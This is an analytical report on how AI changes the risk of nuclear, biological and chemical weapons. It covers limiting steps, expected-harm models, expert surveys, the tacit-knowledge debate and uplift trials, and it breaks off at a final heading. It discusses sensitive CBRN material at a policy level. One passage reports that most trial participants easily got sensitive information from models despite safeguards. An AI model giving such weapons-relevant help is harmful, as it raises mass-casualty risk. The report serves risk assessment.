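# How AI's effect on nuclear proliferation compares with its effect on biological and chemical weapons

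## The three kinds of weapon and what AI could add

Governments class nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, officials, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have asked whether AI makes these weapons easier to acquire or more destructive. The answer depends on the weapon, because the three kinds work differently and require different things to build.

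A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting atomic nuclei and, in the most powerful designs, also fusing them. Every design requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the nuclear field as tightly regulated, less commercial than biology and slower to change.

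A biological weapon uses a microbe or virus, or a toxin that a living thing produces, to cause disease or death. Some of these agents are contagious, and a virus that spreads between people can kill far from where it was released. Others, such as anthrax, harm mainly people who come into contact with the spores. Much of the underlying science is civilian. Bajema and Zarka point to the biotechnology sector's start-ups, university laboratories and service companies, whose methods are used in medicine and agriculture but could in principle also be used to make a weapon.

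A chemical weapon poisons its victims. Examples include chlorine and phosgene gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. These nerve agents block impulses between nerve cells and can paralyse the heart and diaphragm, according to UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a United Nations reference page. Under the legal definition, a toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, may count as a chemical weapon depending on its intended use, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, so toxins from living things fall into both the chemical and the biological class.

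This comparison excludes radiological devices, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They need no fissile material, so they are a poor guide to how nuclear weapons spread.

### From intention to weapon

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or the ability to make it, to actors that lack it. These actors may be states, including latent states, which have the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons but have not built any. They may also be non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal networks or individuals acting without a government.

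Bajema and Zarka divide the path to a weapon into five stages:

- **Research and development:** gaining the knowledge and turning it into workable processes.
- **Acquisition:** obtaining source materials, equipment and facilities.
- **Production:** moving from small quantities to the amount a weapon needs.
- **Weaponisation:** turning the material into a usable weapon.
- **Delivery:** getting the weapon to its target.

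An actor has to complete all five stages. The stage at which an attempt is most likely to fail is the limiting step, because the chance of completing all five can't be higher than the chance of completing that one. Suppose an actor has a 90 percent chance of completing each of four stages and a 1 percent chance of completing the other. The chance of completing all five is then about 0.7 percent. Perfect help with the four easy stages would raise it only to 1 percent, while doubling the chance at the hard stage would double it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biology and concludes that large gains at the early, informational stages may hardly change the real risk unless the later stages also become easier.

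Much of the difficulty at those later stages comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes several kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using laboratory tools. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of adjustments that nobody has documented but that a person could put into words. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields, so no single member of a team has all of it. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help with the weak and communal kinds but leave the somatic kind largely untouched, at least until laboratory robots take over more of the manual work. Bajema and Zarka are more doubtful. The experts they interviewed thought AI was most valuable to people who already have the skills to spot its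 errors, and Bajema and Zarka add that working with AI may itself require new tacit knowledge.

### Uplift, and two kinds of AI

Uplift is how much AI raises an actor's chance of making or using a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates uplift with a diagram of a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI adds a few more. The actor can't do harm while rungs are still missing, so even a model that adds many may not add enough.

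Assessments of AI's effect can easily neglect to compare what an actor can do with AI to what the same actor could do without it. Sandbrink recounts a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. They found a good deal, but no second group tried the same task with an ordinary internet search, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added. Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which appears in written plans and protocols, from real uplift, which appears in laboratory work.

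Novice uplift is the added capability AI gives people without training in the field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to AI often performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer, and suggests that AI may be eroding the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. This inference is reasonable for expertise but weak for the somatic (bodily) part of tacit knowledge, because computer tasks don't require handling any materials.

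Raising the ceiling means giving new capabilities to actors who already have skill or money. Bajema and Zarka reserve "uplift" for novices and treat raising the ceiling as its counterpart. In the wider sense defined above, uplift includes both helping novices and raising the ceiling, so readers comparing sources need to check which sense each author intends.

The two effects correspond roughly to two kinds of AI. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and answers questions on almost any subject in plain language. A specialised scientific tool learns from data in one field and does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or the toxicity of a chemical. Sandbrink argued that, in biology, language models would mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while biological design tools would mainly extend what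 the most capable people could do. Together, the two could make those extended capabilities available to more people.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have begun adding chat interfaces to chemical and biological design software so that people without expertise can use it. The report notes that there is little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear.

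This division fits nuclear weapons less well. Stewart (2024) suggests in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* that language models could write code for engineering simulations or serve as an interface to existing simulation software. But specialised tools need training data, and Bajema and Zarka observe that the basic science of nuclear weapons is public while the critical design details remain classified. A state with its own secret data could therefore train a tool that others could not.

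### The expected-harm formula

Uplift alone does not settle how much risk AI adds, because a large improvement in a hopeless attempt may matter less than a small improvement in a promising one. Risk analysts therefore multiply several factors together:

**Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds technically × chance that nobody stops it × harm if it succeeds, summed over types of actor.**

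**AI's contribution = the sum with AI − the sum without AI.**

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a shorter version for catastrophic terrorism, with only attempt rate, success rate and severity. The longer version splits success in two to separate an attacker's technical ability from the work of police and inspectors, which AI may also improve. If AI improves their work enough, it could lower the risk from a given weapon. The risk without AI should be estimated as carefully as the risk with it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have experts first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, as a separate step.

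The sum runs over types of actor because the same model helps different actors differently, which a single average would hide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but that a modest gain by a state could matter more.

Two published models use numerical estimates in such a formula. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) covers terrorist groups that steal, buy or receive a weapon or fissile material.

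| Factor | Righetti: engineered virus | Bunn: terrorist nuclear bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | People at three levels of training × share who would try | 2 groups × 0.3 attempts each = 0.6 |
| Technical success | Share able to make a virus × 20% chance that it starts an epidemic | 20% chance of getting a weapon or material × 40% chance of a working bomb |
| Nobody stops it | Share who would escape being caught or stopped | Partly within the acquisition figure; 70% chance of delivery and detonation |
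| Harm | 2.5 million deaths | $4 trillion |

Righetti then supposes that a future AI system enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Without new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so AI adds 12,000. These totals come from simulations over a range for each input, so multiplying the central values in the table does not reproduce them. The increase comes from more people being able to make a virus and more people trying, since the harm per epidemic is the same in both cases. The estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths for the case with AI, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a lower central figure of 8,000.

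Bunn's example uses one plausible set of inputs and gives a yearly chance of nuclear terrorism of about 3.4 percent, or 29 percent over ten years. The article cites informed estimates for a decade that range from 1 to 50 percent. It predates modern AI, but AI's effect can be included by changing the inputs. If AI raised the chance of turning stolen material into a working bomb from 40 percent to a hypothetical 50 percent, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 3.4 to about 4.3 percent.

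The two results are a poor basis for comparing the two weapons. One measures deaths and the other dollars, and neither includes a state that builds its own weapons, which is the central case in nuclear proliferation.

The factors also influence one another. Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they can succeed, and Sandbrink similarly argues that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if AI makes it look achievable. Bajema and Zarka, by contrast, complain that writing on AI and biology dwells on capability and neglects intent, although most violent groups have kept to methods they already know. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is about this first factor, on which tests of AI models have little bearing.

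Protective measures also act on different factors. Model safeguards, which AI developers use to stop their models from helping with weapons, aim to limit technical success. They include refusals and classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers). IAEA safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and accounting of nuclear material, raise the chance that somebody notices a programme in time. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack or supplied its materials, may reduce the number of attempts by making punishment more likely.

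### One label for four different risks

Official documents often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. AI developers use the label too, including in some of their capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add protections. The label is convenient for administration, but it can lead people to treat evidence about one kind of weapon as evidence about all of them.

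In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives CBRN a single set of traits, including a direct path from misuse to harm and effects that stay mainly with those involved. Chin then models only a biological pathway, which he describes as a subset of CBRN. The historical example is also biological, the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people. The closing summary still has one row for all of CBRN, although the analysis does not cover enrichment, reactors or a state's decision to build a bomb. The shared traits do not fit every biological case either, since an epidemic kills people who had no part in the events that began it.

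A test in which novices do better at virology with AI is evidence about only one factor in the formula, technical success, and only for biological weapons. It does not change the estimate for nuclear weapons, because skill in virology does not help anyone obtain fissile material. It is a mistake to generalise from such a test to all "CBRN" weapons, or to take the difficulty of obtaining fissile material as reassurance about all of them. Stewart wrote in 2024 that most work on AI and CBRN concentrated on chemistry and biology, and that production processes differ so much that each technology needs its own examination. Righetti warns that even within biology, anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses from the one for lone attackers.

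The usual view is that AI adds most to the risk from biological weapons, less to the risk from chemical weapons and least to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its supporters argue that a nuclear bomb needs material that is hard to make, and that making it usually takes a state and is difficult to hide. Biological weapons, they argue, depend more on expertise, which AI can partly supply, and much of the equipment is civilian.

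## Finding the step that holds each weapon back

The low ranking of nuclear weapons depends on the claim that the limiting step for most actors who want one is getting fissile material. AI mainly supplies knowledge, such as explanations, calculations, designs and troubleshooting advice. Better knowledge does little for an attempt that has almost no chance of getting the material.

Specialists in nuclear security commonly hold this view. VCDNP (2025), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, accepts that a non-state actor might be able to build a crude device using public information, but describes access to nuclear material as "the main bottleneck". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an AI industry body, likewise treats access to high-quality material as a bigger obstacle than hazardous knowledge. Their agreement is weaker evidence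 than it looks, because the Forum drew on workshops it ran with VCDNP. Both sources also focus on people who would have to steal their material. A state can make its own, so the argument needs separate support for states.

### How large the material barrier is

A uranium bomb needs a much higher share of uranium-235 than the less than 1 percent found in natural uranium. Raising that share takes an industrial process called enrichment. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it from the used fuel. Both routes take large, specialised plants.

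The IAEA, which inspects such plants, plans its work around a unit called the significant quantity. Its 2022 glossary defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes, which gives a rough idea of how much of the work lies in enrichment.

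Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency's figures allow for losses during processing, so they are not the minimum for a bomb, though people often take them to be. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium rather than 8. The difference matters to inspectors, who have to notice a diversion in time, but it matters much less when comparing weapons, because a group that cannot get 8 kilograms of plutonium will rarely be able to get 4.

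The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, the first nuclear programme, up to the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Based on the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, about 63 percent of this went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and 21 percent to Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

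Cost is only a rough guide to where an attempt is likely to fail. The Manhattan Project ran several enrichment methods side by side, an expense that a later programme could avoid. Part of the money for Oak Ridge and Hanford also paid for learning, because engineers had to work out how to build and run new kinds of plants. The claim that AI cannot help with fissile material is strongest for a group that hopes to acquire it ready-made and weaker for a state that plans to produce it, since production is partly a matter of knowledge.

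### What biological and chemical attempts need

Biology has no counterpart to fissile material. Its equipment and supplies are largely civilian, and governments cannot restrict them as tightly as plutonium without stopping ordinary research, so knowledge is a larger part of the barrier to making a weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts in biology and chemistry can point to particular knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but experts in nuclear security find it hard to do so without bringing in the physical protection of the material.

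Materials still matter in biology. Bajema and Zarka note that authorities tightly control access to dangerous agents and that companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe information as an early link in a chain that also requires specialised skills, physical materials and a well-equipped laboratory. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They found no study that traced a gain in information through the rest of the chain, and called for research on the whole chain.

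If 30,000 people could already do this, something other than ability must explain why attacks are so rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes a similar point about the United States, which produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year and has seen very few attacks. Few trained biologists seem to want to carry one out. That is somewhat reassuring about biologists, but less so about AI, which could extend the ability to people outside the profession. If the number of people able to attack grew tenfold and the same share of them were willing, the expected number of capable attackers would also grow tenfold.

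Chemical weapons fall between nuclear and biological ones. Governments control many precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, but industry trades chemicals in huge volumes and some precursors have legitimate uses. An attacker who wants mass casualties needs a lot of poison, because it does not multiply or spread from person to person. Bajema and Zarka report that acquiring large quantities of precursors remains hard and that an attacker runs a high risk of accidental exposure or discovery. They add that the traditional agents already work, so there is little reason to invent new ones with AI.

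Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Public claims about the limiting step for biological weapons rest largely on old weapons programmes, a few known attacks and expert opinion.

### A worked example

An invented example shows what the limiting-step argument does and does not establish. Suppose an attempt to build a weapon has two knowledge steps and one material step, and AI improves the chance of completing only the knowledge steps. The numbers below are the chances of completing each step, with the material step last.

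| Actor | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group seeking a bomb | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.000004 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.000036 | 0.000032 | 9 times |
| Group seeking a pathogen | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108 | 0.096 | 9 times |
| State that already enriches uranium | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.085 | 1.27 times |

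AI makes both groups nine times as likely to succeed. For the group seeking a bomb, however, the added chance is about 3 in 100,000, while for the group seeking a pathogen it is almost 1 in 10. A formula shows why:

**Absolute gain = chance of getting the material × (chance of completing the knowledge steps with AI − chance of completing them without AI).**

The bracket is 0.32 for both groups, since their chance of completing both knowledge steps rises from 0.04 to 0.36. The pathogen group's gain is 3,000 times as large only because it is 3,000 times as likely to get the material it needs. A group seeking a chemical weapon has perhaps a 0.05 chance of getting enough precursors, so it would gain 0.016.

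The state starts out competent, so AI raises its chance of success by only about a quarter. But it has a good chance of producing fissile material, and its absolute gain of 0.085 is close to that of the pathogen group. The state therefore ranks last by relative gain, behind the two groups, which are level, but by absolute gain it ranks just behind the pathogen group and far ahead of the bomb-seeking group. The argument from fissile material establishes only that AI adds little for actors who have no way of getting the material, not that AI is no help with nuclear weapons.

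The result for the state also depends on the assumption that AI doesn't help with the material step. If AI helped the state's engineers run their plants and raised the chance of completing that step from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall chance of success would reach 0.486. The gain from AI would then be 0.166, about twice as large as before and well above the pathogen group's. For the group seeking a bomb, even doubling the chance of getting material, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, would make no practical difference, because its overall chance of success would still be less than 1 in 10,000.

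These are the chances that a single attempt succeeds technically. Comparing total risk would also require the other factors in the expected-harm formula, and far fewer states than groups are in a position to make an attempt.

### What specialists expect at each stage

Bajema and Zarka asked specialists how much AI would affect each stage of weapons development over the next five to ten years. Their study for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, took a year and is dated September 2025. They began with a literature review and interviews, then sent out a survey of about 150 questions with rating scales and space for comments. They directed respondents to questions about the weapons they knew and let them skip any outside their field. For most core questions, 20 to 42 people answered on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological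 weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the findings at a workshop.

The table gives the main judgements in the study.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Useful for simulation where good data exist; less so for classified designs | The strongest effect, especially in designing proteins and searching the literature | Strong for predicting toxicity and designing molecules |
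| Acquisition | Some help with supply chains; no substitute for fissile material | Helps people identify what they need; controls and screening remain | Helps with finding suppliers; large quantities remain hard to get |
| Production | Modest gains in manufacturing; possible help with enrichment | Automation helps, mainly for well-resourced actors | Better process control; skilled handling remains essential |
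| Weaponisation | Better simulation and non-nuclear parts | Little relevant data, and living agents remain hard to keep effective | Some help with design; experiments remain necessary |
| Delivery | Better guidance and targeting for states | Help with planning, but results remain unpredictable | Help with planning |

Most respondents agreed that specialised predictive tools could help with nuclear weapons design, but they expected only modest help from generative AI, which produces text, images or models. They thought 3D printing and robotics would help slightly in making ordinary components, but doubted their value for the most sensitive ones. AI might help operators improve an enrichment process or find faults in it, but respondents thought the lack of data and the complexity of the process would limit this help. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall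 cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

The biological findings are less consistent. Respondents saw automation as a major aid to scaling up production, particularly for well-funded actors, but Bajema and Zarka describe AI's effect on scaling up as limited in their separate analysis of trends. Both could be true of different actors, since a state with a modern plant can automate in ways that a group in a makeshift laboratory cannot. Either way, the study supports the idea that AI helps most at the start of a biological programme, where the work is most digital.

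Respondents expected AI's greatest near-term effect on any of the weapons to be in planning, operational support and disinformation. Attempts don't usually fail at any of these steps. But false reports during an attack could make the harm worse, so AI might matter even if it never helped anyone build a weapon.

In the study's best-known phrase, AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", by which the respondents meant that it speeds up actors who already have expertise and resources but does not bring untrained actors up to their level. Many of the experts interviewed thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. People who hold that view would set the values for untrained groups' knowledge steps with AI well below the 0.6 in the worked example.

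Bajema and Zarka's study supports the usual ranking of AI's effects on the three weapons but suggests that the differences are small. They expect AI to change nuclear weapons development less dramatically than biological or chemical weapons development, but they deny that it has fundamentally changed the barriers to any of the three. They also warn that attention to biology may be drawing resources away from other dangers.

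The evidence is expert opinion and has several weaknesses. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the researchers deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments, who may know more than the public record contains but may also share assumptions. The published summary reports that "most" or "a majority" agreed, usually without percentages, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. Largely separate panels assessed the three weapons, so a nuclear engineer's "modest" and a biologist's "major" may not be on the same scale, which weakens any ranking of the weapons based on these judgements.

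The study is also dated, because its respondents were judging models that AI companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Bajema and Zarka caution that their assessment could change quickly, and they name three developments that could enlarge AI's role: closer integration with robots that do hands-on work, models that master the basic laws of physics, biology and chemistry, and models that match or exceed human knowledge in every field. Capable robots would weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, and much of the survey's reassurance about biology depends on that barrier.

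### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think this barrier is already weak. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger by wrongly assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They propose breaking practical skill into separate tasks, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. Once someone has described a task, a language model can explain it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that this follows from their definition of tacit knowledge, under which knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone can express it.

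Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, worked alone and learned largely from the internet. He also had to choose between methods and deal with unexpected problems, skills that supposedly take an apprenticeship to learn. Brent and McKelvey also cite past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses as evidence that text can convey such work. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

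Breivik needed help with basic questions and still succeeded in making explosives, which is evidence against the view that people who need such help cannot use the answers. But chemicals do not die, mutate or become contaminated as living agents can. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* reports that Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than routine work with animal viruses. Even if they are right, one success doesn't show how often untrained people try such work and fail.

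The case is also hard to use as evidence about AI because Breivik managed without a language model. If his example carries over to biology, then even before AI arrived, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier, and the risk was higher, than people supposed. That would not by itself increase AI's contribution. The evidence about AI comes from the conversations with the three models, which tested whether the instructions were accurate but not whether a novice could carry them out.

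Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues the other side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that analysts underestimate the barrier because they count only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Some personal skill is unconscious, so the people who have it cannot describe it. A team's communal knowledge largely disappears when the team breaks up. Other tacit knowledge depends on how an organisation arranges its work, and secret programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that make learning harder.

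Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years of experiments. The factory had the complete written instructions that a perfect AI assistant might provide, and it also had samples and professional staff.

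Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that a novice cannot tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. Even correct advice would need adjusting, because water, equipment and reagents differ between laboratories. Each stage after designing an agent requires different skills and exposes the agent to contamination or loss, so a small team has to combine kinds of expertise that its members are unlikely to have.

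Each side's example fits only part of the problem. Stepnogorsk was a large-scale state factory, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Starting an epidemic would be a different task, so the delays at Stepnogorsk may overstate its difficulty. Nobody could ask the written protocols a question, either, whereas a user can ask an AI model for help when something goes wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that several models now outperform most expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting practical work. This supports Brent and McKelvey on the tacit knowledge that people can put into words. It does not settle the unconscious and shared parts, which only trials with people in real laboratories can test.

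The outcome matters for the comparison because the worked example had no separate step for hands-on skill, which amounts to assuming that Brent and McKelvey are right. If the pathogen group instead has only a 0.05 chance of acquiring that skill, and AI doesn't change that chance, the group's absolute gain falls from 0.096 to 0.0048. That is still 150 times the gain of the group seeking a bomb, even if that group faces no such step, but only about one-eighteenth of the gain of the state that enriches uranium.

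So the dispute over tacit knowledge hardly affects the ranking of untrained groups, for whom fissile material remains the greater obstacle. It matters much more for comparing a group seeking a pathogen with a state seeking a bomb. The group may gain as much from AI as the state does if Brent and McKelvey are right, but if Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the largest gain in the example is in the nuclear case.

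The first of these results needs a qualification, because the argument that words can convey practical skill also applies to nuclear weapons. Running an enrichment plant takes know-how, and if AI can turn that know-how into usable instructions, it should help states that are learning to make fissile material. In that case, the specialists in the survey may have been too confident about the nuclear barrier as well. The effect would probably be smaller than in biology because much of the relevant nuclear experience is secret, except for a state that could train a model on its own records.

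## Reading the tests of AI models

Experiments are the most direct evidence of how much AI helps people, and they can settle part of the dispute over practical skill. Most concern biology, a few touch on chemistry, and very little about nuclear weapons is public. They also cover different steps toward a weapon, so two impressive results may not be evidence of the same thing.

### Three kinds of test

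A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements and the respondent must pick all the true ones, so guessing rarely works. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering in their own fields scored 22.1 percent.

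Benchmarks cost little to run, and developers can repeat them for every new model. But they test the model without a human user, and nobody handles any materials. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on benchmark questions in early 2025, and that this left it unclear whether a novice could use the model to do laboratory work (METR, 2026).

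In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow up on its answers and explore subjects that no public benchmark covers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) consider this a good way to discover that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor way to measure uplift across a population of users. Red-teaming usually has no comparison group working without the model.

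In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some participants AI and others only the internet, then compare the results. In a planning trial, participants write a plan and experts mark it. In a laboratory trial, they do the practical work, which is closer to making a real weapon, though still not very close. No trial can let people make a weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes and leave out most of acquisition, weaponisation and delivery.

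What a trial measures also depends on its comparison group. The AI company Reflection ran a small trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's new model, Beam, and the other used Kimi K3, an existing model. This design estimates what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available. Even if the two groups did equally well, both models might still be much more helpful than an internet search. Reflection adds that the results were not statistically significant and that the study did not check whether any of the plans would work.

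### Biology on the computer and in the laboratory

Gupta and colleagues list two early planning trials, a 2024 study by RAND with 15 teams that found no significant uplift and one by OpenAI with 100 participants that found at most a mild effect. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The results are consistent with newer models giving more help, but they don't measure a trend, because Anthropic's groups had only 8 to 10 people each and the three organisations used different tasks and marking schemes.

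The largest gains come on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices, 10 from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific or technical training and some programming experience. They worked on tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

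The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. With practice, novices could close that gap even if the models did not improve. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work directly. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours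 of training in using AI beforehand. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to request.

The researchers used a harmless virus and modelled the five tasks on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their main measure of success, registered in advance, was completing all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. The difference is far too small to be meaningful.

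AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group reached more of the intermediate steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

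So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

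The worked example in the previous section assumed that AI tripled a novice's chance of completing each knowledge step, from 0.2 to 0.6. A tripling is just above the trial's interval, which suggests that the example overstated how much the AI of 2025 could help. The comparison is loose, because the laboratory tasks mixed knowledge with manual skill.

Models that beat virologists on a benchmark gave novices little help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. In the AI group, confidence in the models fell over the weeks, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

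*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, attributes more of the novices' failure to the models. It examines one task in which participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21 percent) went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Measured against those 29, the 12 successes are a rate of 41 percent.

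That figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, because those who chose correctly may have been the most able, and the others might have failed at the lab work anyway. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues show that bad advice caused part of the failure that others had blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge. The finding partly supports both sides of the dispute over practical skill. Ouagrham-Gormley was right that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. But developers can fix wrong advice much more easily than a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

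Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Gupta and colleagues list two other laboratory studies, which had only 8 and 10 participants. One found no evidence of uplift and the other found a trend in favour of AI. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Their study also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

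Even a clear result in a new trial would not imply a proportional increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Laboratory success is only part of one factor in the expected-harm formula, and the forecasters evidently did not expect the other factors to rise proportionally.

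### What the newest model reports add

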